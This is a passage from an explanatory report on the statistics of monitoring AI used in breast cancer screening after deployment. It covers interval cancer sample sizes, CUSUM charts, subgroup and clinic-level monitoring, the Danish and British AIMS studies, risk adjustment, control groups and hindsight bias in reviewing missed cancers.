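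These figures also depend on knowing the usual rate exactly. MASAI's rate of 1.76 per 1,000 comes from only 93 cancers, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 2.1. Because the baseline is this uncertain, even an audit with unlimited new data would detect a 20% rise only about 58% of the time.

A programme can instead screen a comparison group without the AI over the same period. Chance then affects both counts, which doubles the variance of the difference between them and so doubles the sample needed. Detecting a 20% rise takes about 193,000 women in each group.

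### The Danish low-risk examinations

Radiologists in Denmark's Capital Region found 14 cancers among 53,438 low-risk examinations. Suppose nobody had read those examinations, and that low-risk women would otherwise have had 1 interval cancer per 1,000, an illustrative figure.

Analysts would expect 53.4 interval cancers, and the square root of that is 7.31. The alarm line would be at 7.31 + 0.82 = 8.13, or about 66 cancers. If all 14 missed tumours were diagnosed before the next screen, the expected count would rise to 67.4. Its square root, 8.21, is 0.16 standard deviations above the line, so the chance of an alarm would be about 56%. If half of them were diagnosed by then, the expected count would be 60.4, which is 0.72 standard deviations below the line on the same scale, and the chance would be about 24%.

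The result is sensitive to the assumed background rate. In an earlier sample of 114,421 women from the same programme, Vejborg reports 327 interval cancers within two years, or 2.9 per 1,000. Women whom the AI rates low risk should have a lower rate, but even at 2 per 1,000, the chance of noticing all 14 extra cancers would drop to 37%.

With the background rate back at 1 per 1,000, the region would need about 101,000 low-risk examinations to have an 80% chance of noticing that the AI was missing more, if every missed tumour surfaced. At its 2022 pace, those examinations would take roughly two years, plus time for follow-up. If half the missed tumours surfaced, the region would need about 384,000 examinations, or eight years' worth.

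Missing 14 cancers in 53,438 examinations might be acceptable given the radiologists' time saved, but a programme relying on interval cancers would have trouble distinguishing 14 missed cancers from none. The radiologists found the 14 straight away, but they had to read every examination and recall 215 women to do so.

### CUSUM charts

The formula assumes that analysts choose a sample size in advance and test once. If they test every month at the 5% level, chance will sooner or later set off an alarm in a programme where nothing has changed. A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart is designed for repeated checking. E. S. Page developed it in 1954 to monitor industrial production. After each new batch of results, the analyst updates a running total:

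new total = old total + observed count − reference value, or 0 if the result is negative

The reference value lies between the count expected normally and the count expected under the fault, so the total tends to fall during normal performance and rise when the fault is present. Resetting negative totals to zero prevents a long good run from pushing the total so low that it hides a later decline.

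Suppose results arrive in batches covering 5,000 women each. Analysts expect 8.8 interval cancers per batch normally and 17.6 if a fault doubles the rate. The best reference value for detecting a doubling is 8.8 divided by the natural logarithm of 2, or 12.7.

| Batch | Interval cancers | Count minus 12.7 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −3.7 | 0 |
| 2 | 14 | +1.3 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 8 | −4.7 | 0 |
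| 4 | 18 | +5.3 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 15 | +2.3 | 7.6 |
| 6 | 20 | +7.3 | 14.9 |

With an alarm limit of 10, the chart raises an alarm at the sixth batch. A limit of 5 would raise it at the fourth but would also cause more false alarms. A single batch with 18 cancers is enough to cross the limit of 5, and chance alone produces a batch that bad about once in 235 batches.

Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, used simulations to measure this trade-off for another rare outcome, a low Apgar score, which means that a baby is in poor condition five minutes after birth. At a hospital in Bristol, the rate was 2.9 per 1,000 among women who had given birth before. The paper's chart weights each birth with logarithms, so its limits are on a different scale from those above.

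| Alarm limit | Average births between false alarms | Average births to detect a 50% rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3,500 | 1,460 |
| 1.5 | 9,390 | 2,710 |

They chose the lower limit because they were more worried about missing a decline. Applied to records from 2005, their charts raised four alarms, two for first births and two for later ones. The hospital had 27 low scores that year, about ten more than expected, so the rise was probably real. But with roughly 2,000 births in each group, the charts would produce one or two false alarms in an average year, so some of the four may have been due to chance.

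A national screening programme could not use such a low limit. At 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000, it would get a false alarm about every 5,800 examinations, or 17 a year if it screened 100,000 women. It would have to raise the limit and accept a longer delay in noticing that the AI is missing more cancers.

The method suits surgery better because deaths after major operations are much more common than interval cancers. Researchers first used a CUSUM chart for surgery in 1994, to follow heart operations on children. *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* (Steiner, Cook and colleagues, 2000) describes a version designed for a British heart centre where 6.6% of patients died within 30 days. With the alarm limit they chose, the chart would give a false alarm every 9,600 patients on average, or about once in nine years. If the odds of death doubled, it would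 raise an alarm after an average of 215 patients. That many patients would include about 14 deaths at the usual rate, while a screening programme needs about 8,000 women to see 14 interval cancers.

Steiner and colleagues also adjusted the chart for how ill each patient was before surgery. The death of a low-risk patient adds 0.67 to the total, compared with 0.26 for a high-risk patient. One experienced surgeon's chart raised an alarm without this adjustment but not with it, because the surgeon had been taking harder cases.

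### Subgroups

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, warn that average measures can hide a decline among particular groups of patients. Suppose a fault doubles interval cancers in a group that makes up a tenth of the women screened. The overall rate rises by only 10%, and detecting that increase requires screening 369,000 women. Analysts who track the group separately need data on about 5,100 of its members, which means screening about 51,000 women in all.

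They have to know which group to track, though. If they track ten groups and test each at the 5% level, they have about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Testing each group at the 0.5% level brings that chance back to 5%, but they need about 9,700 women per group to detect a doubling. That is still far better than relying on the overall rate. Detecting a 20% rise at the 0.5% level, however, takes about 182,000 women per group.

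Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) studied Google's mammography AI as part of the British AIMS research programme. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, they estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points takes 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers per subgroup. They say finding that many would take 10,000 to 15,000 examinations, which looks too low. Their own data contain 876 screen-detected cancers in 115,973 examinations, and at that rate it would take about 20,000 to 26,000.

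Even a study of that size included few cancers in some groups. Of the 1,132 women of mixed ethnicity, 21 had cancer, so the AI's sensitivity in that group could have been anything from equal to the first reader's to 16 percentage points lower. A later two-month run at two screening services added 9,266 examinations, still too few for firm conclusions about fairness. Monitoring subgroups by interval cancers would take even longer, because interval cancers are several times rarer than cancers found at screening.

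### Errors nobody has seen yet

An AI may also have faults so rare that they have not yet caused a known error. If an error occurs at rate *p*, the chance of not seeing it in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about 5% when *np* = 3. So after *n* cases without the error, analysts can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/*n*.

*Missing data as data* attributes this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug-safety specialists use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial, including within age and sex groups.

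If an AI has never assigned one woman's result to another in 100,000 examinations, the true rate could still be 3 in 100,000, or 60 mix-ups a year in a programme that screens two million women annually. For a subgroup with 1,000 examinations, the upper limit is 3 in 1,000, which is higher than the whole interval cancer rate in MASAI. The rule also only works if somebody would have noticed the error, so unchecked cases cannot count towards *n*.

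*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) did the same calculation for driverless cars. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

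If deaths do occur, measuring the rate takes far longer. Estimating it to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, or (1.96/0.2)². At the human death rate, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate safety before the cars went on sale.

By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, close to the 275 million miles. It reports 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than its human benchmark, or about 3 crashes where the benchmark predicts 58. This is strong evidence about severe crashes, but the figure combines deaths with serious injuries, so it doesn't show how the rate of deaths alone compares. Waymo accumulated most of those miles by running a taxi service, so the public was exposed to the risk while the evidence built up.

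### Process measures

Analysts can also reduce the sample they need by counting something more common than the final outcome. Mant and Hicks (1995), in *Detecting differences in quality of care*, calculated how much this would help when comparing hospitals' care for heart attacks. They imagined two hospitals with identical patients. One uses none of the treatments that trials had proved effective, and 30% of its patients die. The other uses them 31% as much as it could, and 25% die.

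It takes 1,350 patients at each hospital, or three years of admissions, to detect the difference using death rates, but only 27 patients at each using records of who received the treatments. When the death rates are 30% and 29%, detecting the difference takes 73 years using death rates and four months using treatment records.

The difference is so large because the treatments change the outcome for only a minority of patients, while the records show directly who received them. The example favours process measures because one hospital does not use the treatments at all. A record of drugs given would not reveal a poor cardiac arrest team. Mant and Hicks acknowledge that process measures are appropriate only where evidence shows that the process improves outcomes.

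The recall rate has a similar advantage for AI. The AIMS researchers ran Google's system at two screening services without letting it affect care, and reviewed its recall rates after about two weeks. It would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. The researchers changed the threshold after only 3,678 examinations. However, a high recall rate is evidence of false alarms, not of missed cancers.

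For missed cancers, the nearest equivalent is to have radiologists re-read the cleared examinations, but this reduces the number of examinations needed by less because visible misses are also rare. If the Danish AI's misses doubled from 14 to 28 per 53,438 low-risk examinations, radiologists would need to read about 34,000 examinations to detect the change. Monitoring outcomes, with the same background of 1 interval cancer per 1,000, would require about 125,000 examinations if every missed tumour surfaced and about 431,000 if half did. Re-reading therefore takes between a quarter and a twelfth as many examinations, compared with a fiftieth in the main heart-attack example.

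### Pooling results across clinics

People who favour outcome-based monitoring can reply that clinics could pool their data. A clinic that screens 5,000 women a year would need 19 years of examinations to detect a 20% rise in interval cancers, but 20 such clinics together could detect it with one year of examinations. Feng and colleagues point out that a hospital monitoring its AI alone gives up the data from other institutions, and they suggest that hospitals contribute to national surveillance.

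Pooling the clinics' results works well for faults that affect every clinic, such as a bad software update, but it is much less useful when the fault is local. If one of the 20 clinics installs the software wrongly and its interval cancers double, the pooled rate rises by only 5%. Detecting that rise takes about 1.4 million examinations, or more than 14 years. The problem would probably show up in the clinic's own figures from a single year's examinations, once follow-up was complete.

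The AIMS data contain a fault of this kind. The AI recalled 6.3% of women in 77,840 examinations from an older model of Hologic mammography machine, and 10.9% in 4,692 examinations from a newer model. The combined rate was 6.6%, so anyone looking only at that figure would see almost nothing unusual.

A national programme can pool its data and also chart each clinic separately. If it tests 20 clinics once a year at the 5% level, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm each year, so it needs either a stricter limit or staff to investigate the alarms. Recalls are common enough to chart at each clinic, but a local fault that only caused more missed cancers could leave the recall rate almost unchanged. A clinic that screens 5,000 women a year would need about three and a half years of examinations, plus the follow-up, to detect a 50% rise in interval cancers.

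## Can a change in outcomes be pinned on the AI?

With enough examinations, analysts can show that a rate has really changed. They still have to work out why, because the women, the machines and the radiologists change as well as the software. Finding the cause is hard even when the rate improves, as it did in Denmark's Capital Region.

### Before and after AI in Denmark

*Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening* (Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues, 2024) compared 60,751 women screened in the 13 months before the region introduced AI with 58,246 women screened in the 11 months after. Cancer detection rose from 0.70% to 0.82%, and the share of women with a false alarm fell from 2.39% to 1.63%.

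But the group screened with AI had also gone longer since their previous mammogram, a median of 993 days compared with 845 for the group screened before AI. That gave tumours almost five more months to become visible. The median interval was 17.5% longer and the detection rate was 18.4% higher, so if cancers built up in proportion to the time since the last mammogram, the delay alone would explain nearly the whole increase.

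That assumption probably overstates the delay's effect, because during a longer wait doctors diagnose more tumours from symptoms before the screen. The extra cancers in the AI period were also disproportionately small, whereas a delay should give tumours time to grow.

A more direct check compares women who waited about the same time. Vejborg gives detection rates for three bands of waiting time. The numbers of women in the table are estimates based on the widths of her confidence intervals.

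| Time since last screen | Detection before AI | Detection with AI | Women before AI | Women with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00–2.33 years | 0.73% | 1.03% | 25,000 | 1,200 |
| 2.33–2.66 years | 0.64% | 0.96% | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| 2.66–3.00 years | 0.66% | 0.77% | 750 | 33,000 |

Detection was higher with AI in all three bands, and it did not rise steadily with the wait in either period. Both facts are evidence against the delay as the main explanation. But only the middle band has many women from both periods, and it is the only one where the difference is too large to attribute to chance. Even in that band, the waits are imperfectly matched. The band runs from about 851 to 972 days, and most of its women from before AI had waited less than 878 days, while those from the AI period had probably mostly waited closer to 972.

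The fall in false alarms may be partly a return to normal, since the region's recall rate was unusually high in the year before AI was introduced.

Introducing the AI also involved several changes. It sorted the mammograms and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, and in May 2022 the region raised the score below which one radiologist could read a mammogram alone. The recall rate was 2.72% before that change and 2.29% after it. According to EMJ's *AI Enhances Screening Accuracy*, the researchers planned to measure the effects of the sorting, the marking and access to earlier mammograms separately. An auditor who found a decline in outcomes would need the same breakdown to know what to fix.

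In an editorial quoted in RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*, Amie Lee and Sarah Friedewald wrote that the study's minimum follow-up of 180 days was too short to judge how many cancers the new arrangement missed.

### A better ratio with the same rate

A later analysis led by Lauritzen added two years of interval cancers. It covered 270,974 women, 156,151 of them screened with AI. Detection rose from 6.5 to 7.8 per 1,000, and the interval cancer ratio fell from 30.3% to 26.7%, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. Sensitivity is 100% minus this ratio, so it rose from 69.7% to 73.3%.

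Because its denominator includes screen-detected cancers, the ratio can fall either because fewer cancers surface after an all-clear or because radiologists find more at screening. The interval cancer rate shows which of the two happened, and it follows from the published figures:

interval cancer rate = detection rate × ratio ÷ (1 − ratio)

- Before AI: 6.5 × 0.303 ÷ 0.697 = 2.83 per 1,000
- With AI: 7.8 × 0.267 ÷ 0.733 = 2.84 per 1,000

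The rate of cancers that surfaced after screening was about 2.8 per 1,000 in both periods, so the ratio improved because radiologists found more cancers at screening.

Because the inputs are rounded, the calculated change could be anything from a 1% fall to a rise of 2 or 3%. The calculation also assumes that the detection rate and the ratio describe the same women. Chance adds more uncertainty than either of these. The rates imply roughly 320 interval cancers before AI and 440 with it, and counts of that size are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 13% lower to 16% higher with AI.

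If all of the 1.3 extra cancers per 1,000 would otherwise have surfaced within two years, the interval cancer rate would have dropped to about 1.5. Most of them evidently would not have surfaced that soon. The cancers found with AI were more often of types that tend to grow slowly, so, as in MASAI, some may only have been found one screening round early and others may never have caused harm.

A longer wait would produce the same pattern, because it leaves more tumours to find at the screen and has little effect on how many are found in the following two years. The women in the first study, who had waited longer, presumably make up more than a third of the AI group.

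Still, radiologists did 36% fewer readings, and there is no sign that more cancers were missed. This is a weaker claim than the fall in the ratio suggests, but it is what a programme most needs to establish when it cuts its radiologists' workload.

Relying on the ratio alone could be dangerous in an audit. With detection at 7.8 per 1,000, interval cancers could have risen by a fifth, to 3.4 per 1,000, and the ratio would have been the same as before AI.

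### Google's system in two London services

Outcomes improved in the Danish study, but the cause was unclear. In the British AIMS study, an early measure became much worse even though the AI was about as accurate as before.

Kelly and colleagues set the AI's threshold for each of two screening services using mammograms from around 2016. When they ran the AI on new mammograms in late 2023, it at first recalled two to three times as many women as the first human readers did.

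The researchers raised the AI's threshold so that it would recall at most two percentage points more women than the first reader. At the first service, the AI then recalled 6.7% of women and the reader 4.7%, which was just within the limit. At the second, the AI recalled 10% and the reader 4.7%, which was far over it.

Yet the AI was still good at telling cancers from normal images. Its AUC was 0.98 on both the old mammograms and the new ones, counting only cancers found at screening. The cut-off was wrong for the new images. Someone who saw only the recall rate could easily have concluded that the AI itself had failed.

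Kelly and colleagues blame changes over the eight years between the two sets of mammograms. The services had acquired newer machines, on which the AI recalls more women. The human readers had become more selective, especially at the second service, which widened the gap between them and the AI even where the AI had not changed. The mix of women also varied, and more of those screened after the threshold changed had cancer. The researchers do not say how much each cause contributed, and it would be hard to separate them because they were all present at once.

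Some of the data's age was unavoidable, because the researchers needed 39 months of follow-up to know which women had cancer, including cancers found at the next screening round. A threshold tuned to complete outcomes therefore reflects the machines and readers in use more than three years earlier.

Comparing the AI with a human who reads the same mammograms does not solve the problem of case mix. In the older data, the AI recalled 7.1% of women attending for the first time, and the first reader recalled 11.8%. Among women who had been before, the overall figures imply that the AI recalled about 6.4% and the reader 4.5%. First-timers were 14% of the women screened, so the AI recalled more women overall. At a clinic where they made up 30%, the two would recall about the same number, even though neither's skill had changed.

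### Risk adjustment

Analysts use risk adjustment to try to remove the effect of differences in case mix. They use past cases to estimate each woman's chance of cancer from facts such as her age and the time since her last screen. They add up these chances to get the expected number of cancers among the women who attended, then compare it with the number observed.

A simple calculation from the Danish table shows that the detection rate would have been 0.66% if the women in the AI period had been diagnosed at the pre-AI rate for their band. The observed rate was 0.82%, so on this calculation the longer wait explains none of the increase.

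However, the two groups barely overlap, so the adjustment relies on the few women in the overlap. Three-quarters of the AI-period women in the table are in the longest band, where the pre-AI rate comes from only five cancers among about 750 women. Vejborg's confidence interval for that rate runs from 0.08% to 1.25%. Using those limits in the calculation gives expected rates of 0.2% and 1.1%, and the observed rate is well within that range.

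Adjustment also cannot account for anything missing from the records, such as an unrecorded family history. And it can hide the harm an auditor is looking for. Suppose analysts compare deaths from breast cancer and adjust for how advanced each tumour was at diagnosis. If the AI misses tumours, some women will be diagnosed later and more will die. But the adjustment will offset those extra deaths, because advanced cancer has a higher expected death rate, and the AI will appear to have done no harm. Analysts should therefore adjust only for facts that were settled before the AI processed the mammogram.

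### Controls and staggered starts

A concurrent control is a group screened over the same period without the AI. Anything that affects both groups equally, such as a backlog or a change in how the registry records cancers, does not alter the difference between them, even if nobody has measured it.

The groups being compared still have to be alike. In Germany's PRAIM study, women in both groups attended the same sites in the same months, but radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Random assignment removes that choice. The interval cancer rates that Gommers and colleagues reported for the randomized MASAI trial are therefore better evidence about cause than the Danish figures, but they measure only the combined effect of the software and the radiologists.

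Denmark has no such control. National detection also rose, from 6.1 per 1,000 in the 2018–2020 round to 6.6 in the next, so something besides the region's AI may have contributed to the region's increase. But the national figures include the Capital Region, so its own increase accounts for part of the national rise.

A programme could keep a permanent control group by having two radiologists read a random tenth of examinations without AI. By the sample-size method for interval cancers, it would need about 1.07 million women in total to detect a 20% rise, compared with 386,000 if the groups were equal. At 100,000 screens a year, that would take nearly 11 years. Over that time, the control group could become a less reliable comparison, because radiologists who mostly work with AI may come to read differently without it. And if the AI is better, the women in the control group would receive worse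 screening.

Another option is to run several AI products side by side. Imperial College London describes EDITH, a British trial that compares different AI tools across 30 sites. If the sites are similar and one product's results fall behind the others', a change in the population is an unlikely cause. This comparison would not reveal a weakness that all the products share.

In a staggered introduction, clinics start using the AI at different times, preferably in random order. The clinics still waiting show what would have happened without the AI, so no permanent control group is needed. Suppose detection rises from 6 to 8 per 1,000 at a clinic that starts in January, and from 6 to 7 at a clinic that has not started. The estimated effect of the AI is then 1 per 1,000 rather than the full rise of 2.

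This comparison fails if something else changes when the AI is introduced. If a clinic buys new X-ray machines and new software in the same month, analysts can't separate their effects. Many interval cancers diagnosed in a clinic's first year with AI will follow screens done before it was introduced, so analysts have to sort them by screening date. The comparison also ends when the last clinic starts using the AI. After that, an auditor can get new comparisons only by staggering software updates, and there is no control group for a fault that develops at every clinic between updates.

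### Hospital death rates and record review

A similar dispute arose over deaths in English hospitals, and researchers compared the statistics directly with expert review. A hospital-wide standardised mortality ratio divides the deaths at a hospital by the number expected from its patients' recorded characteristics and multiplies by 100, so a score of 115 means 15% more deaths than expected. In 2013, after a public inquiry into care at the Mid Staffordshire trust, a government review used persistently high ratios to select 14 hospital trusts for investigation. It also recommended a study of whether the ratios were related to avoidable deaths.

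*Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios* (Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues, 2015) tested whether trusts with higher mortality ratios had more avoidable deaths. Experienced doctors reviewed the records of 3,400 patients who had died, 100 from each of 34 trusts, and judged 3.6% of the deaths more likely than not to have been avoidable. In a trust whose ratio was 10 points higher, the share of deaths judged avoidable was on average only 0.3 percentage points higher (confidence interval −0.2 to 0.7). A second widely used mortality ratio gave almost the same result.

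If avoidable deaths at an average hospital doubled from 3.6 to 7.2 per 100 deaths, its mortality ratio would rise from 100 to only 103.6. Differences in how ill the patients are can easily produce a gap of that size. Differences in record-keeping can too, because a hospital that records its patients' other illnesses more thoroughly will have more expected deaths and a lower ratio. Hogan and colleagues warn that adjusting for case mix can even increase the bias. Interval cancer totals are also insensitive to errors, because only about 7% of interval cancers in England are plain misses, so doubling those misses would raise the total by only about 7%.

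Defenders of mortality ratios usually say that inspectors should use them to decide where to look, not as a verdict. That is a reasonable use for an imperfect statistic, but only if high ratios are more common where care is poor, and Hogan and colleagues object that nobody had shown that they are. Their own study doesn't completely settle the matter, because its confidence interval extends beyond 0.5, which they had named as the smallest association that would matter clinically. They also accept that ratios for particular conditions can be useful where death is common and the clinical data are good.

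Defenders can also question the reviewers' verdicts, because the reviewers often disagreed. Two doctors independently reviewed 486 of the deaths, and their agreement on which were avoidable had a kappa of 0.45, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Because so few deaths were avoidable, this means that when one doctor called a death avoidable, a second would have agreed a little less than half the time. Such random disagreement makes the estimated association less precise but does not shrink it towards zero, so it cannot by itself explain the weak result. Reliable verdicts would have required at least five reviewers per record, which the researchers could not manage.

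Before-and-after comparisons are also hard to interpret when they rely on expert review. The share of deaths that reviewers judged avoidable fell from 5.2% in 2009 to 3.0% in 2012–13. Care may have improved, but the later patients appeared sicker, the wording of the review form had changed, and doctors may have become more reluctant to criticise colleagues.

The government nevertheless planned to rank hospitals by reviewing 2,000 deaths a year. Abel and Lyratzopoulos (2015), in *Ranking hospitals on avoidable death rates derived from retrospective case record review*, argued that the method was unsuitable, partly because it is difficult to decide whether any single death was avoidable. The 2,000 reviews would also come to only about 14 for each of England's 141 acute trusts, and at an avoidable death rate of 3.6%, a typical trust would have one avoidable death or none among them. Hogan and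 colleagues recommend using record reviews to find problems that a hospital can fix, not to compare hospitals.

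## Can outcomes be interpreted without expert readers?

Breast screening programmes already use case review as Hogan and colleagues recommend, to find problems they can fix. Radiologists re-read the earlier mammograms of women with interval cancers to separate the tumours that readers missed from those that nobody could have seen.

### Sorting interval cancers

Reviewers in England put each interval cancer into one of the four categories in the *Breast screening* guidance.

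| Category | What the reviewers find |
|---|---|
| Satisfactory | The earlier mammogram looks normal or benign |
| Satisfactory with learning points | Signs are visible with hindsight, but not all readers would have recalled the woman |
| Unsatisfactory | The cancer is obvious, and every reviewer would have recalled her |
| Unclassifiable | The images taken at diagnosis are missing, or the clinic had already recalled her for tests on the same breast |

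If the reviewers disagree, the case goes into the second category and doesn't count as a plain miss. This strict rule probably helps explain why plain misses make up such a small share in England. The three-year gap between screens also matters because it gives new tumours more time to appear. Houssami and Hunter (2017), in *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers*, cite a Dutch review of 800 interval cancers in which misses made up 31% of those diagnosed in the first year after the screen and 19% of those diagnosed in the second.

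Reviews elsewhere have found larger shares. In southern Sweden, researchers collected mammograms from 461 women with interval cancers, and two radiologists classified the 429 that were usable. Moshina, Larsen and colleagues did the same for 46 Norwegian cancers in *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (2026). *Mammographic classification of interval breast cancers and artificial intelligence performance* (2025) covers 148 cancers from an American hospital that screens women every year.

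| Place | Not visible | Faint signs | Plainly missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | 80% | 13% | 7% |
| Southern Sweden | 61% | 26% | 13% |
| Norway | 41% | 41% | 17% |
| American hospital | 30% | 48% | 17% |

A further 5% of the American cancers were missed for technical reasons. In the Swiss study *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) used only two categories. Three radiologists saw no abnormality that called for further tests in 82 of 119 cases (69%) and classed the other 37 (31%) as potentially missed.

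Ranking the programmes by these figures would be a mistake, because their screening intervals differ and their reviewers had different information when they looked at the images.

### Hindsight

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how easy it was to foresee. A radiologist who knows that a woman developed cancer will look harder at her old mammogram, and one who knows where the tumour was will look there first.

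*Influence of review design on percentages of missed interval breast cancers* (2005) measured the effect in Norway. Six radiologists reviewed 231 interval cancers under several sets of rules. When they read the images individually, mixed with other cases and without knowing which women had cancer, they classed 20% of the interval cancers as missed. When they knew the diagnosis, the figure was 36% (83 cancers). Under the strictest rule, which required at least four of the six to call the image probably malignant, it was 1.3% (3 cancers).

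Individual reviewers also differ. Houssami and Hunter describe an Italian experiment in which six radiologists read 20 interval cancers mixed with 80 normal examinations. When the radiologists did not know that the set contained interval cancers, each classified between 2 and 8 of them as missed. After they saw the images taken at diagnosis, the range narrowed to between 7 and 10, and the average share classified as missed rose from 24% to 42%. They probably agreed more because they were all looking at the right spot. High agreement among informed reviewers is therefore poor evidence that a competent reader would have caught the tumour at the time.

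Mixing in normal cases helps, but reviewers who know they are in a review still expect to find something. Gordon, Borugian and Warren-Burhenne (2006), in *A True Screening Environment for Review of Interval Breast Cancers*, disguised old films as current ones and added them to radiologists' daily work, at most one a day. The radiologists overlooked most of the cancers again, and only 3 of 21 were classed as missed in the original reading, compared with 6 in an ordinary review that included normal cases. A difference of three cancers is tiny, but it is in the same direction as the results of the larger studies.

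A two-stage review is easier to organise. In the Norwegian study *Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening*, five radiologists first read 110 examinations blind. All five called 53 of them normal, and those stayed in the "not visible" group without further discussion. The radiologists looked at the diagnostic images only for the other 57, so a tumour that all five had overlooked could not be reclassified as an error in hindsight.

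Anyone reviewing an AI also has to decide whether the reviewers should see images that the AI did not. Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026), in *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, had two radiologists review examinations that two AI models had scored as high risk but in which no cancer appeared over six years. The radiologists rated 56 of 60 examinations normal when they had the women's earlier mammograms, and 35 of a separate group of 60 when they did not. If an AI works without earlier images, reviewers who have them are testing the whole screening arrangement. To test the software alone, they would need to see only what it received.

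### CervicalCheck

Ireland's cervical screening programme, CervicalCheck, became the subject of a national scandal after reviewers re-examined the old smear slides of women who had developed cancer. The programme's laboratories had originally checked these slides for abnormal cells. According to the *Interval Cancer Report CervicalCheck* (2020), which an expert group produced for Ireland's health service, the HSE, the audit covered 1,482 women with invasive cancer, of whom 1,296 had taken part in screening. For 221 of them, the reviewers disagreed with an earlier result.

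The programme did not tell many of these women about the audit. The Irish Times' *CervicalCheck* (2022) reports that some of them and their families, including the campaigner Vicky Phelan, later formed the group 221+. Gabriel Scally, who led the official inquiry, told The Irish Times and other reporters that doctors had passed on the results of "an ill-designed audit" in ways that were "at times obstructive and callous". He also found that slides had gone to laboratories abroad that the programme did not know about.

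In a second review, led by Britain's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists, experts disagreed with the original result for 308 of 1,034 women. gov.ie's *Minister for Health publishes Report of the Independent Expert Panel Review* describes this as in line with English findings. The panel confirmed 55% of the slides that CervicalCheck had first read as negative, compared with 51% in the English audit, according to a 2019 ministerial answer in the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament. So a programme that performs normally can expect reviewers to change nearly half of the negative results among women who later develop cancer. Hindsight may inflate the number of changed results in both countries. The comparison suggests that Irish readers were about as good as English ones, but it does not show how many abnormal slides a careful reader would have caught.

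The courts then had to decide which changed readings amounted to negligence. Ruth Morrissey, diagnosed in 2014, learned only in May 2018 that reviewers had re-examined her smears from 2009 and 2012. The High Court held that screeners should have "absolute confidence" in a sample before reporting it as negative. The health service and the laboratories appealed over that standard and lost, according to The Irish Times' *HSE and labs lose appeal over standard of care*. But the Supreme Court said it was "demonstrably wrong" to read the judgment as making every error visible in hindsight negligent. The High Court had found one laboratory negligent in assessing whether the 2012 slide was adequate, but not in its screener's failure to spot anything suspicious on it, because competent screeners could have differed about that, as The Irish Times' *‘Doomsday predictions’ over court approach to cervical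 case dismissed* explains.

The expert group warned in 2020 that the cost of legal claims and their effect on recruitment could put the programme at risk of collapse. The claims have cost the state nearly €19 million, including €6.6 million in damages, according to a state auditor's report covered in The Irish Times' *CervicalCheck claims cost State nearly €19m* (2026).

The expert group recommended both reviewing old slides and counting outcomes. It proposed individual reviews for women who ask for them, anonymised and blinded reviews (or legal protection) for quality control, and an annual interval cancer rate. CervicalCheck had re-read hundreds of cases without calculating this rate, which would have put them in context. Only three of the 17 screening programmes that answered the group's survey calculated one, so there was no international benchmark.

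### The pathologist's judgement

Outcome data also contain expert opinion from the start. A tumour enters a cancer registry because a pathologist examined tissue and called it cancer.

*Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore, Longton et al., 2015) compared the diagnoses of 115 American pathologists, who each read slides from 60 biopsies, with the consensus of three experts. The pathologists matched the experts on 96% of invasive cancers and 84% of cancers still confined to the milk ducts, but on only 48% of cases of atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer). The test set contained far more borderline cases than pathologists normally see, so they disagree less in everyday practice.

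Disagreement between pathologists should have little effect on an audit of missed cancers, because England's interval cancer rate counts only invasive tumours, on which they nearly always agree. It can affect the cancer detection rate more, because that rate includes early cancers confined to the ducts, which are harder to diagnose. In the Danish region that introduced AI, the share of screen-detected cancers that were not invasive then rose, so more of the apparent benefit depended on these harder diagnoses.

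AI is entering pathology too. In 2021 the FDA authorised Paige Prostate, which marks suspicious areas on prostate biopsy slides for a pathologist to check. If such software ever makes the diagnosis alone, a screening AI's results will depend on another AI's diagnoses, which will also need auditing. Patients' later outcomes would be a weak check on those diagnoses, because doctors treat the cancers the software reports, which changes the outcomes.

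### Judging an AI by the trend alone

Supporters of outcome-based monitoring can reply that an audit doesn't need to explain any single case. Tumours that were invisible at screening account for a fairly steady number of interval cancers, so if the total doubles after a software update and nothing else has changed, a programme can withdraw the update without anyone reviewing the mammograms.

That answer works for large faults, but smaller ones are harder to detect because most interval cancers are not plain misses. In England, an AI that doubled the plain misses would raise the interval cancer rate only from 3 to 3.21 per 1,000. By the sample-size method used earlier, detecting that rise would require about 435,000 women. If reviewers sorted the cancers first and analysts counted only the plain misses, it would require about 43,000.

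Those 43,000 women would have about 138 interval cancers, so having two reviewers read each case would take fewer than 300 readings. This is a very good use of a radiologist's time, but it doesn't shorten the wait for the cancers to appear.

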